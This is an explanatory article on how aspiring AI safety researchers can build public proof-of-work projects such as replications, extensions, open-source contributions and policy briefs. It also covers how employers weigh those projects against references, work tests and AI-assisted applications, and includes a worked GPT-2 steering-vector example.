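# Proof of work: producing public AI safety projects before being hired

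## What are candidates advised to do, and who advises it?

Career advisers, training programmes and some employers advise people who want to work in AI safety to start doing the work before they are hired. They suggest, for example, rebuilding a published experiment or running a small study, then putting the code and a write-up of the results online. This public evidence of ability is called proof of work, a phrase borrowed from cryptocurrency, where a computer must show that it has done computational work before the network accepts its entry in the shared ledger.

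AI safety is the attempt to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Technical researchers test models for dangerous behaviour, study what goes on inside them, and look for better ways to train and contain them. People in governance work on laws, standards and company policies. Most of the advice concerns technical research, especially experiments on existing models, because a newcomer can do some of these at home and show somebody the result.

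### Who hires, and why it is hard to get in

Technical safety researchers work for AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and for nonprofits, governments and universities. The nonprofits include METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own, and Redwood Research, which studies how to prevent harm from a system that may be unsafe. The British government employs safety researchers at its AI Security Institute.

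The field is small. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good with their work, estimates in its guide *AI safety technical research* that about 300 people were working on technical approaches to existential risk from AI in 2022. By January 2026 the field was growing by roughly 25% a year, according to a figure Ryan Kidd quoted in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. Applications to MATS, the programme Kidd helps to run, were growing by 40 to 70% a year.

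MATS is the best known of the mentored programmes, in which a newcomer does a fixed-term research project under an experienced researcher. It lasts twelve weeks, mostly in Berkeley and London, and provides a stipend of $6,400 a month plus housing, meals and travel. The mentors come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Redwood Research and elsewhere. According to *Applying to MATS*, fellow and mentor typically agree on the project's scope in the early weeks, and the fellow then revises the plan as results come in. MATS counts 75% of the alumni who finished before 2026 as working in AI safety or security. The teaching explains some of this, and the selection of fellows presumably explains a good deal of it. There are now many similar programmes, including Astra, Pivotal, LASR Labs and Anthropic's fellowship.

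Fellowships are hard to get into. Kidd said that MATS accepted 4 or 5% of the people who filled in the first form in its latest round, and about 7% of those who went on to apply to particular mentors; he preferred the second figure. For the summer 2026 round, MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 126 offers from 2,203 applications, or 5.7%. Of the applicants who selected the empirical track, 6.4% got an offer, compared with 3.8% of those who selected policy and strategy (people could select several tracks, so the groups overlap). Kidd recalled that Anthropic's fellowship accepted around 2%.

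These numbers reflect a shortage of people to supervise newcomers. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Overall, they described a field where money is often available but each senior researcher can supervise only so many juniors well. Organisations therefore hire people who need little supervision, and rely heavily on references from researchers they know.

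Reports about the AI safety job market appear to conflict. Marius Hobbhahn applied for safety jobs in 2022, reached several final rounds without an offer, and then ran hiring at Apollo Research, a safety organisation. In *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market* (2023), he wrote that there were far more good applicants than positions. In January 2026, Kidd reported that hiring managers with money and a clear need find it extremely hard to hire. Both can be right if employers are short of people who can do useful work almost at once and with little management, and each man says something close to that. Such a shortage would also explain why a finished project might interest an employer, since the person who finished it has already completed research without a manager.

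### Who gives the advice

80,000 Hours gives the plainest instruction. Its guide recommends that people who have another job or a degree to finish practise machine-learning engineering through replication, which means rebuilding a published experiment to see whether its result appears again. It advises them to upload the work to GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, or blog about their progress, so that they can prove they did it when they apply for jobs. This advice suits research contributors better than research leads. The guide describes contributors as people who mainly carry out experiments and must program very well, and it presents replication as a way to build that engineering skill. Research leads choose what to study and mostly have PhDs.

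The same guide includes two rough tests from employers. Google DeepMind's safety team once wrote that it would probably want to interview a would-be research engineer who shared its interests and could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. For a hiring manager at Anthropic, the test was whether a candidate could write a complex new feature, or fix a very serious bug, in a major machine-learning library within a few weeks. Both test skill, and a candidate could pass either in private. The advice to do such work publicly comes mostly from the advisers, but it is sensible, since an employer has no other way of knowing what a candidate can do.

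Employers have since backed that step. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) summarises answers from 38 leaders of organisations working on AI safety, who strongly emphasised making one's work public, such as projects, blog posts, comments, videos and useful tools. They said employers need to know that a candidate can do the job and is proactive, energetic and reasonable. The summary is a short newsletter that doesn't report how many leaders made this point. It also records what leaders recommend, which may differ from what decided their last hire.

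The programmes give their own applicants much the same advice. MATS urges them to publish blog posts and share findings to build a track record and cultivate references. Kidd says that to get hired, a person needs output with their name on it, enough technical skill, and references from people whom employers trust. He calls good research and strong references costly signals because they are harder for weak candidates to produce than for strong ones, which lets employers tell the two apart.

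BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, recommends projects most strongly. *Should you do an AI safety research / engineering project?*, its undated post for graduates of its technical course, reports that hiring managers in government, nonprofits and AI companies all told BlueDot that an excellent project is one of the strongest hiring signals (observable facts that change an employer's estimate of a candidate). The report may be accurate, but it is second-hand and names none of the managers. BlueDot also has an interest in recommending projects, since it has its own project course to fill and ends the post by inviting readers to join it.

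Among employers, Anthropic gives the most explicit advice. On its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, it tells candidates who have done interesting independent research, written a thoughtful blog post or contributed to open-source software to "put that at the top of your resume" (wording still there on 23 November 2026). This comes just after a statement that about half the technical staff had no prior machine-learning experience, so the point seems to be that such work can stand in for a conventional background. But the page covers hiring across the whole company, not only in safety, and Anthropic is advising candidates on how to present a project they already have, which is weaker than advising them to start one.

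Hobbhahn, writing in his own capacity and not for Apollo, mainly advises candidates to get good at the work they want to be hired for and to provide what he calls legible evidence of that skill. He suggests that people who want a job testing models or studying their internals do a project of that kind and put it on GitHub, or do one under a MATS mentor, which he thinks is much easier than working alone. He illustrates the value of a public project by comparing two imaginary candidates, one with a project and one without.

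Only some employers ask for a public project. Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team looks for belief in the mission, agency and teamwork, according to Farquhar and Shah (2026) in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*. Applicants send a CV, ideally with a blunt two-paragraph note on why they would fit and why they want to join, and the team does not ask for a public project in the post. Google DeepMind does ask for a portfolio of code repositories, papers or blog posts in its advertisement for a different job, *Research Scientist, Agentic Safety*. METR evaluates candidates "primarily through work tests", according to its job advertisement *Member of Technical Staff, Research*. Its hiring process, described in METR's *Careers*, is some combination of a coding screen, take-home work tests (tasks that resemble the job), interviews and a trial of about two days on site. Redwood Research lists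 an interest in AI safety, communication skills and, for technical posts, experience with machine learning and software engineering; it points people who want a fellowship to MATS and Astra. A public project could help with nearly all of these requirements, by giving applicants something to show on a CV or by serving as practice for the tests.

### Alongside applications, instead of them, or after them

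People who repeat the advice often treat three different recommendations as one, though a candidate would spend the next six months quite differently depending on which they followed.

Hobbhahn advises candidates to do projects and keep applying. He thinks the bar for applying is much lower than many people assume, and his own rule was to apply if he would take the job and expected to get past the first interview. He considers even a failed application useful, because job descriptions list the skills to build, technical interviews show the level required, and conversations with staff reveal current research that the organisation won't publish for months. MATS also encourages people to reapply and says that it routinely accepts candidates after numerous attempts. An older post from the same circles, *Don't think, just apply! (usually)*, suggests about twenty applications a year for anyone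 looking for work.

A recent success story partly supports the advice to apply. In *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, a candidate with no safety project, and no machine-learning experience on their resume, describes getting into the autumn 2026 round under mentors at OpenAI. They tell others to apply even if they feel unqualified. But eight of the nine MATS research groups they applied to rejected them, as did two other fellowships. They also had evidence of research ability from three papers in mathematics and automated planning, one of them written with a well-known mathematician.

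The opposite recommendation is to do projects instead of applying. Its fullest statement is *Stop Applying And Get To Work* (Pauliina, 2025), a late-2025 post written mostly by Pauliina, an applicant. She writes that she started moving into AI safety full-time in March 2025 and prioritized jobs and fellowships for about seven months. By then, she says, the number of applicants had risen so fast that entry-level positions were practically impossible for entry-level people to get. She also argues that repeated applying trains the wrong skill, because the applicant gets better at "signaling competence rather than actually being competent". Her advice is for people who expect very powerful AI soon, have been struggling to find a position, can motivate themselves, and have a sufficient financial safety net.

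Pauliina advises readers, instead of sending applications, to pick the risk they most want to reduce and the one to three interventions most likely to reduce it, find out who is already working on those, and write to them with a specific offer of help. Any proof of work is a by-product, seen mainly by the person who received the help. She states as an assumption that somebody who does a great job as a volunteer is more likely to get hired or funded than somebody who applies cold.

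The view from the hiring side comes from plex, a pseudonymous contributor who had encouraged her to write, in a footnote that readers may mistake for hers. plex would rather take on someone who has spent a few months trying to build useful things than someone who has spent them on applications, even if the projects went nowhere. plex gives the example of handing over Alignment Ecosystem Development, the organisation behind the resources on AISafety.com, to Bryce Robertson, a volunteer who had been helping competently for a while. This is a single case, offered by someone who already held the view. The copy on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Stop applying and get to work*, lacks the footnote.

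Pauliina's position is milder than her title suggests. In the comments she says she wouldn't discourage anyone from applying for a job if they have good reason to expect an offer. One reader who could not afford to give up paid work suggested a split of roughly 80% projects and 20% applications. Another reader objected that the advice doesn't work well for lobbying and policy advocacy, where a newcomer without the right network and credentials can do little and may do harm. Pauliina answered that she also meant small, safe offers of help, such as fixing mistakes on an organisation's website. The people MATS interviewed lend the objection some support, since they thought direct placement in a real policy process was far more valuable than a policy project done alone.

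She and Hobbhahn mainly disagree about how much applicants learn from being rejected. The benefits Hobbhahn describes come largely from interviews, and he was writing in 2023. In the summer 2026 round at MATS, mentors reviewed only 804 of the 2,203 applicants. The other 1,399 may have learned something from the forms and tests, but not what a researcher in the field thought of their ideas. On that evidence, her complaint has become stronger since he wrote, at least for people who are repeatedly rejected at the early stages.

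BlueDot advises candidates to apply first and do a project later if they already have a strong portfolio or strong technical skills, because hiring managers told it that candidates often underestimate their experience or overestimate what a role requires. The managers also said they do not penalise people for reapplying. 80,000 Hours similarly says that strong software engineers could apply now for contributor roles in empirical research, even without a background in machine learning.

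BlueDot's answer to whether people without such a record should do a project is "probably yes if you can code", by which it means being able to finish a simple coding project independently, read other people's code and find one's own errors. The advice is aimed at people who are applying for research and engineering roles and not getting them, people who are unsure how they want to contribute and could try the work with little commitment, and people early in their technical training who will learn faster on a real problem. BlueDot advises anyone who cannot code yet to learn that first. It advises against a project for people who want to do one only because they think there is no other way to contribute, especially if they are several years into a career and already have expertise that others are spending months trying to acquire.

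## What kind of project is worth making, and how is it done?

In *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market*, Hobbhahn explains the value of a project by imagining two candidates for a job in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. Both have a decent background in machine learning, share the organisation's aims and have interesting research ideas, but candidate B has also done a three-month interpretability project and published the code.

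The employer can judge B far more accurately. It can read B's code to see how skilled B is. B probably enjoyed the work, since B applied to do more of it. Finishing the project and writing a report also took productivity and endurance. B is now three months closer to being useful in the job. The two candidates share about five years of education, but Hobbhahn thinks these three months make a huge difference to the employer.

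The comparison favours B a little, because A apparently did nothing else with the time. If A had spent those months as an engineer at a machine-learning company, an employer would find it harder to rank the two. The example is still a good guide to choosing a project, because each inference rests on something specific that B did. An employer can't judge skill from code that nobody can follow, and learns little about endurance from a project that the candidate gave up halfway. A project gives a head start only if it resembles the job, and Hobbhahn says that if candidates ask, most organisations will tell them which skills they are looking for.

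### Kinds of project

Advisers often suggest replication first, because beginners can check their work against the published result. In *Ryan Carey on how to transition from being a software engineer*, notes from 2019, Carey, then a safety researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, tells engineers to spend a month trying to replicate a paper from the safety workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He thought one to six weeks of full-time work was normal for a beginner, and that anyone who needed much longer would probably have to build up their skills before working in the field. *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment Teams*, a post from about 2022, gives a rough test for research engineers, which is whether they can replicate a typical paper in a few hundred hours. Two hundred hours is five weeks of full-time work, so the two estimates roughly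 agree.

Both estimates predate coding agents (AI systems that write, run and debug code largely by themselves), so they are a better guide to how hard the work used to be than to how long it will take now. An agent can produce the code quickly, but when the results don't match the paper's, the newcomer still has to find out whether the cause is a bug or a detail the paper left out. Emailing the researchers a specific question sometimes settles it.

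Carey said finished replications were fine to share and would "pad CVs", but were not of great interest otherwise.

An extension starts from a published result and changes one thing, such as the model or the data. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team (mechanistic interpretability means explaining a model's behaviour from its internal workings), recommends replicating a key result and then extending it. One of his examples builds on the finding that a single direction in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, controls whether it refuses a request. Testing this on a new model is easy because a newcomer can reuse the original data. Using the same method to study something other than refusal is harder because it needs new data. For most beginners, an extension seems better than a pure replication because it includes the same check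 on their code and also produces something new to readers.

In a small original study, the newcomer tries to answer a question that nobody has answered. The experiments can be as simple as those in an extension, but finding the question also takes research taste, the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. *So you want to work on technical AI safety*, a post by a researcher at the safety organisation Timaeus, suggests implementing a paper first, then taking on an open problem that looks like a weekend's work and expecting it to take longer. Another way to start is to explore a model that somebody has made strange on purpose. Nanda suggests models trained to keep a secret word, which the newcomer tries to uncover by as many methods as possible.

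Open-source tools are better evidence for engineering jobs. The Timaeus researcher recommends putting a project on a tidy GitHub page. It can be as small as a weekend hackathon project and doesn't have to be about safety. Contributing to an established library is harder and probably better evidence, because the newcomer has to understand a lot of other people's code and persuade the maintainers to accept the changes. Nanda told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that a contribution to a meaningful open-source library often interests him more than membership of a particular lab.

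Governance has no equally standard first project, but the nearest equivalents are a policy brief and a literature review. A brief takes one decision that a particular body has to make, such as whether a regulator should require companies to report AI incidents, then compares the options and recommends one. A review sets out what researchers have found on a question and where they disagree. Readers can't rerun a policy argument as they can rerun code, but they can check whether the author understood the law or the literature and dealt with the best objections. It therefore makes sense to choose a narrow question, so that an expert can quickly check the details.

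### Nanda's three stages

Nanda advises learning the minimum and then picking up the rest by doing research. He wrote this advice, last revised in September 2025, for mechanistic interpretability, which he considers unusually easy to learn alone because experiments give quick results and need little computing power.

The first stage lasts at most a month, or about 200 working hours. The newcomer, who already knows some Python and basic machine learning, writes a simple transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) from scratch. They also learn to code a few core techniques, such as the linear probe, a simple classifier that tests whether a model's activations carry some piece of information. Nanda warns against spending months reading papers before writing any code. He also says newcomers shouldn't expect to feel finished after a month, since they can fill the gaps they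 find during a project.

For the next two to four weeks, newcomers do throwaway projects of one to five days each. If they have learned nothing in two hours, they should try another approach, and after two or three dead ends they can pick another problem. After each project, they spend at least an hour reviewing what worked, what didn't and what they would do differently.

The third stage is a series of one- or two-week sprints. After each sprint, Nanda's default is for the newcomer to move to something else unless the project looks truly promising. Sprints that go well grow into longer projects, which he recommends writing up for the public. A full-time learner who followed this timetable and then did a three-month project like candidate B's would finish about five months after starting.

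Nanda orders research skills by how quickly a learner gets feedback on them. Researchers find out within minutes or hours whether an experiment runs, but they may need weeks to learn whether it was the right experiment and months to learn whether the idea behind it was any good. He therefore tells beginners to practise the skills with quick feedback first and to take their ideas from published papers or a mentor.

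Publishing comes late for the same reason. A beginner's first projects are probably badly chosen, and polishing each one for publication would take time from practising the skills that improve fastest. In Nanda's experience, beginners also tend to become confident in their ideas before they can recognise the bad ones, so their early results are more likely to be wrong. But when a project goes well, he wants them to set aside proper time for writing, because people often notice a missing experiment, or first understand what the project was about, while writing it up.

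This differs from 80,000 Hours' suggestion that people blog about their progress as they go. Carey also advised people doing their own research to get feedback early, on a forum or in a shared document. For people who find publishing intimidating, Nanda suggests a private document that a few people can comment on. This offers most of the benefit without publicly attaching the author's name to a mistake.

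He also thinks a well-analysed negative or inconclusive result is much better than a poorly supported positive one. He argues that exciting results deserve extra suspicion, because most true results are unexciting while a fair number of false ones are exciting. Newcomers who believe only positive results are worth sharing will be tempted to rely on weak evidence. He often thinks well of people who release careful negative results and poorly of those who exaggerate their results.

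A negative result needs careful analysis because an experiment can fail for mundane reasons. If a probe finds no sign of deception in a model, readers will want to know that the same code can detect deception when it is present. A newcomer can show this by first running the code on a case where the answer is already known.

### Where to publish

Nanda compares four places to publish. They differ in the effort they require and in legibility, meaning how easily a stranger can see the work's value without studying it.

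| Venue | Effort | Legibility |
|---|---|---|
| Blog post, on a personal site or a forum such as LessWrong | Lowest | Low: strangers have to read it to judge it |
| arXiv paper | Slightly more than a good blog post, plus an endorsement for first-time authors | Much higher, because it has the familiar form of a research paper |
| Workshop paper | Peer review, with a much lower bar than a conference | Higher again, since reviewers have accepted it |
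| Conference paper | Highest; easier with a co-author who knows the conventions | Highest, especially outside AI safety |

Nanda believes that people overestimate the bar for arXiv and workshop papers, and that peer review matters less in mechanistic interpretability than in most academic fields. Conference decisions also depend a lot on luck. In one NeurIPS experiment, a second committee would have rejected half of the papers that the first had chosen as highlights. A blog post can be enough to get its author noticed. Hobbhahn writes that people who invited him to apply for a job or help with a project almost always mentioned one of his posts.

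arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, has become harder for outsiders to use. An email address from a reputable research institution used to be enough for a first submission. Since 21 January 2026, as Library Learning Space (2026) reported, first-time authors have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their own field. The endorser doesn't have to check that the work is correct, but should know the person or look at the paper. arXiv suggests finding an endorser among the authors of related papers, especially those the newcomer has cited, and asks people not to email large numbers of them. A newcomer with a mentor can probably get an endorsement in a day. Someone working alone has to persuade a stranger.

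The tighter rules are partly a response to AI-assisted writing. According to Boboris's *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, and now limits each person to two a month. That limit will affect few newcomers. The greater risk for them is a year's suspension for submitting unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that don't exist (CERN Courier, 2026).

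arXiv is a poor home for some first projects. Its moderators may decline course projects and papers that they find unoriginal, so a plain replication probably belongs on a blog. In computer science they now expect literature reviews and position papers to have passed peer review elsewhere, though The Decoder notes that ordinary research on the social effects of technology is unaffected. For a newcomer in governance, that makes a personal site or a forum the realistic place for a review.

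### A worked example

One of Nanda's exercises for beginners shows how a small experiment can become a public project. It uses GPT-2 Small, an old language model small enough for a beginner to run. The beginner asks a larger model to write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, runs them through GPT-2 Small and records the activations at a middle layer. The average activation for the happy prompts minus the average for the sad ones gives a steering vector, *v*. While GPT-2 Small writes new text, the beginner replaces each activation *h* at that layer with *h* + *αv*, where *α* sets the strength of the steering. A larger model then rates how happy the text seems, and the rating should rise.

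A prompt's first token (a word or piece of a word) often produces abnormally large activations, so the newcomer leaves it out of the averages. The effect depends heavily on *α*, so they have to try many values.

As it stands, this is an exercise, because everyone knows roughly what will happen. It becomes a project when the newcomer asks a question whose answer is uncertain, such as whether the vector makes the text happier than a cheerful opening sentence would. That sentence is the baseline, the simple alternative that a method has to beat. Nanda insists that people who promote a steering vector show that it works better than changing the model's instructions. For a fair comparison, a newcomer who tries twenty values of *α* should also try a good number of opening sentences, then test the best of each on fresh prompts.

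The result also needs a check that could refute it. Perhaps any large disturbance at that layer changes the ratings, and the direction of *v* has nothing to do with happiness. To test this, the newcomer adds random vectors of the same length as *αv*. If those raise the ratings just as much, the explanation is wrong. This happened with RMU, a method for making a model lose dangerous knowledge. The paper that introduced it credited its success to a meaningful steering vector, but later researchers found that a random one worked just as well.

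The newcomer should write down beforehand what each outcome would mean. They should also read a sample of the texts themselves, because a strong vector can turn the output into nonsense that the larger model still rates as happy.

The repository should let a stranger repeat all of this. It holds the code, the 64 original prompts, the test prompts, every setting the newcomer tried, and all the generated texts with their ratings. A short README explains how to install the code and reproduce the main figure, and the newcomer tests those instructions on a fresh machine. The write-up includes some randomly chosen examples, so readers can see that the newcomer hasn't picked only the best. If an AI system wrote most of the code, Nanda recommends re-implementing the key experiments by hand before publishing.

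Many readers will stop after the first paragraph, so it has to contain the result, the evidence and the main limitation. With invented numbers, purely for illustration, it might read:

> Adding a "happiness" vector to GPT-2 Small raised the average happiness of its text from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 10 on 100 neutral prompts. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect (4.9), so the direction matters. But a cheerful opening sentence worked about as well (6.3), so the vector has no clear practical advantage here. These results cover one small, old model, and another language model rated the text.

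This result is more useful because it is half negative: the reader learns that the vector works but that there is little reason to use it. It still wouldn't impress many researchers, who have seen plenty of steering vectors on small models. A newcomer who wanted to show it to a safety team would do better to repeat the comparison on a current open model, with a behaviour the team studies.

### Showing the work to a team

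The Timaeus researcher recommends choosing a team first, then a small open problem that matches its research. The newcomer works on the problem, then contacts the team to discuss the results and ask for feedback. The researcher thinks that doing this at all puts someone well above the average candidate, and that a particularly impressed team might even create a job. This is one person's opinion, based on experience at smaller organisations, but the approach carries little risk because the newcomer still has the project if nobody replies.

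In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda gave advice on writing the message. He assumes the recipient is busy and may stop reading at any point, so the most impressive facts and the request should come first, with a link to a longer document for details. He is much more likely to answer if he can do so within a minute. Mentorship is too large a request, and he refers people who ask him for it to MATS. Asking whether a particular extension of his paper is a good idea works better, because he can answer quickly and can tell from the question whether the sender understood the paper.

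He also tells people not to email him or anyone as prominent. A paper's first author, or someone who joined the team in the past six months, gets fewer emails and can often give equally useful advice. For the steering project, a newcomer could email the first author of a recent steering paper, give the main result in one sentence, link to the write-up and ask which behaviour would be best to test next. If the author replies, the newcomer can run that test and send back a short note on the result.

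## How much does public work count with employers?

Employers can't see in advance how good an applicant will be at research, and every applicant has a reason to look good. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence built a model of this problem, with education as his example. In the model, workers know their own ability, and any of them can earn more by getting a qualification, but less able workers need more time and effort to get one. If the qualification is demanding enough, only able workers find it worth the trouble, so employers can treat it as a sign of ability even if the course teaches nothing.

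The same reasoning applies to a public project. Suppose a job is worth twenty weeks of unpaid effort to any candidate, and an impressive project takes a strong candidate eight weeks and a weak one thirty. Only strong candidates will do the project, because thirty weeks is more than the job is worth to the weak ones. Unlike Spence's qualification, a real project also resembles the job, so an employer can learn from what is in it as well as from the fact that it exists. But the example assumes that everyone has the weeks to spare, and a strong candidate who doesn't will look the same as a weak one.

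Nanda similarly describes hiring as a bet that a manager makes with little information. Each applicant tries to look like the perfect fit, so the manager needs evidence that is hard to fake. He thinks the best such evidence is good research, shared publicly. If the track record is good enough, interviews may only have to rule out red flags and confirm that the candidate can code and run experiments. Finished work also helps the manager judge productivity and conscientiousness, which Nanda considers very hard to assess in an interview. Newcomers can practise interpretability research at home, but the argument is weaker for jobs where they can't do this.

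### A worked case

A hypothetical example shows how much a strong project could change an employer's estimate of whether a candidate can do the job. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 100 of them could do the job. Half of those 100 have a strong project, and so do 5% of the other 900. That makes 95 candidates with strong projects, 50 of whom could do the job. A candidate with a strong project therefore has about a 53% chance (50 in 95) of being able to do the job, up from 10% before the employer looked at projects.

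The employer starts with odds of 1 to 9 that a candidate is able. Able candidates are ten times as likely as the others to have a strong project (50% against 5%), so seeing one multiplies the odds by ten, to 10 to 9.

The result depends heavily on how often weak candidates produce strong projects. If 10% of them did, the chance would drop from 53% to 36%. When managers praise excellent projects, the word "excellent" matters, because a project that many weak candidates could also produce raises the estimate much less.

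An employer that screens on projects alone still loses 50 of the 100 able applicants. It may accept this because only about one in eighteen of the 905 people without a project could do the job, and a small organisation can't interview eighteen people to find each good one.

### References, and the stage of hiring

The main counter-evidence comes from 23 interviews that John Teichman conducted for MATS Research in late 2025. The interviewees came from AI companies, nonprofits, for-profit safety organisations, think tanks, funders and government bodies. He concluded in his report that employers rely most on direct experience of working with the candidate, or a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague. Either one gives an employer "far richer evidence than credentials, interviews, or even publications".

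Such an endorsement is a calibrated reference, which comes from someone who has worked with the candidate and whose standards the employer knows. Ordinary references count for little because, according to one complaint in the report, every professor calls their students brilliant. Nanda thinks normal reference culture, especially in the United States, amounts to lying, and that the amount of lying varies from place to place. A manager therefore learns something only from referees they know or whose conventions they understand.

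The report is a synthesis of Teichman's impressions and gives no counts, so its findings could reflect near-unanimity or a few memorable conversations. MATS also chose the organisations and has an interest in the answer, since a MATS fellowship is largely a way of getting a calibrated reference. But not all of the findings favour MATS. Some interviewees said three-month fellowship projects are often too short to separate independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week work trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people.

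This doesn't flatly contradict the hiring managers who praised excellent projects to BlueDot, because a project can be among the strongest signals and still rank below a reference. The two reports also seem to describe different candidates. BlueDot was writing for graduates of a thirty-hour course, few of whom would have had a well-known researcher to vouch for them. A project is probably the best evidence such a person can produce alone, and it can get them past the first screening. By the final round, most remaining candidates may have good projects, in which case employers need something else, such as a reference, to choose between them.

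If employers usually base their final choice on references, a project that nobody in the field has read closely is worth less than BlueDot's readers might hope. But Teichman compared references with publications, which often have several authors and may not show who did what. His report doesn't rank repositories written by one person, which don't have that problem.

Kidd lists output, skill and trusted references, which also implies that a reference can't simply replace a project. He told The Cognitive Revolution that even a place at MATS often isn't enough for people who finish without a great piece of work, because the competition is so strong.

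For some jobs a public project counts for much less. AI companies fill many of the roles that put safety research into products with their own engineers, who already know the code. In governance, employers told Teichman that candidates with good technical knowledge often don't understand how government works, for example how Congress differs from the executive agencies. People learn much of this only by working in government, which is why his interviewees valued placements far above policy projects done in isolation. A policy brief is evidence of skill at only part of the job, though governance staff do spend much of their time writing memos and briefs for non-experts. Teichman did fewer governance interviews than technical ones, so this finding rests on less evidence than his technical findings.

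### Work tests

A work test lets an employer see a candidate work without needing anyone to vouch for them. The test for Nanda's MATS group comes close to being a public project. Applicants spend ten hours on an interpretability problem, use AI however they like, and present whatever interesting thing they have found. Kidd says this is MATS's favourite kind of selection, because it is as close as possible to the actual research, and that applicants who fail still have something for their GitHub page. Nanda gains a comparison that ordinary portfolios don't allow, since everyone has had the same time under the same rules. (Presumably he has to trust people about the ten hours.)

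Psychologists have studied for decades how well such tests predict performance. They measure a method's validity, which is the correlation between candidates' scores and how well they do the job, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect prediction. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, compare their own estimates with those in Schmidt and Hunter's standard summary from 1998:

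| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | .51 | .42 |
| Job knowledge test | .48 | .40 |
| Work sample test | .54 | .33 |
| Unstructured interview | .38 | .19 |
| Years of experience | .18 | .07 |

Work samples (psychologists' name for work tests) topped this list in 1998 and are now third. They still predict performance far better than years of experience or an unplanned conversation. Their accuracy also varies less from one setting to another than that of structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same planned questions. Sackett and colleagues found that measures built around a specific job predict performance better than general ones, such as personality tests, which supports the advice to choose a project that resembles the job's work.

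The .33 doesn't transfer directly to public projects, because it comes from tests that employers set and scored themselves. A three-month project provides more evidence than an afternoon's test, but the candidate chose the task, and the employer doesn't know how much help they had. Work samples are also a poor fit for entry-level hiring when the employer expects to teach people the job. By Teichman's account, most safety organisations lack the resources to do that, so work tests make sense for them, though they are hard on newcomers.

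### What AI has done to the signal

AI tools make it easier for everyone to produce something that looks like a strong project. Suppose that, among the same 1,000 applicants, 80% of the able candidates and 30% of the others now have one. The employer sees 350 projects, 80 of them from able candidates, so the chance that a candidate with a project can do the job falls from 53% to about 23%. For a candidate without a project, it falls from 5.5% to 3%. Having a project now impresses employers less, but candidates need one to be considered because lacking one counts against them more than before.

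Strong candidates may also have to work longer on a project. In the twenty-week example, suppose AI cuts the strong candidate's time from eight weeks to six and the weak candidate's from thirty to ten. Both now do the project. To deter weak candidates again, employers have to expect a project more than twice as large, which takes a strong candidate over twelve weeks. Vaccari (2026) derives this effect in a formal model in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*. When imitation gets easier, people have to produce more to prove their ability, and the extra work can outweigh the time AI saves them. In his model, strong candidates do better to rely first on evidence that AI can't easily supply, such as a supervised work trial. They add more polished written work only when employers can't offer enough trials. Vaccari treats ability as fixed, so his model leaves out whatever candidates learn from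 the larger project.

Having a paper on arXiv distinguishes a candidate to employers less than it used to, because arXiv receives so many more papers. Its monthly submissions have doubled in two years, which shows how much easier it has become to produce a paper. The previous doubling, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, took eight years. Boboris explains that there used to be an obvious practical limit on how fast anyone could write papers, and that AI has put that limit in doubt. The new monthly cap, which she calls a stopgap, did not reduce the total at first. arXiv received about 42,000 papers in October 2026, when the cap took effect, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv based the cap on how much its volunteers can read rather than on how much science people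 are doing. She also notes that submissions to its AI category have grown more than sixfold in two years.

Written job applications can become less informative to employers when they take less effort to produce. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send a short proposal with a price. They used a language model to score how well each proposal fitted the job. Before language models were common, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances as much as bidding $26 less, on bids of $30 to $250. Workers who spent more time on their proposals wrote better ones and were more likely to finish the job. By spring 2024, the advantage of a better proposal had fallen to about $15, and better proposals no longer predicted that the worker would finish. When Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which proposals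 carry no information, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

Other studies found smaller effects. In experiments that Columbia Business School describes, AI reduced evaluators' ability to tell skilled candidates from less qualified ones by 4 to 9%. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports that AI improved weaker applicants' cover letters most but didn't win them more interviews, because it mainly improved the standard passages that recruiters care less about. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI came to value good human-written letters more.

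All of this concerns letters and proposals. The Freelancer.com proposals took under two minutes to write on average, so an AI system could replace nearly all the effort in them, but it would be harder to replace the effort in three months of research. AI may even widen some gaps in the quality of people's work. Teichman's interviewees said senior engineers get much more out of coding agents than juniors, because they notice badly designed code and correct it, while juniors often accept it. If that holds for applicants, a strong candidate's repository should still be better than a weak one's. But the employer has to read the code to find out, because a quick look at two tidy GitHub pages may not show the difference.

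The usual reply is that an interviewer can find out whether the candidate understands the work. They might ask someone who did the steering project described earlier why they left the first token out of the averages, or what they would have concluded if random vectors had worked equally well. The evidence on structured interviews suggests that employers should plan such questions and ask every candidate similar ones, since an unplanned chat about the project is a much weaker predictor of job performance. A candidate could prepare by having an AI system quiz them on their own code, but by the time they could answer everything, they would understand it fairly well.

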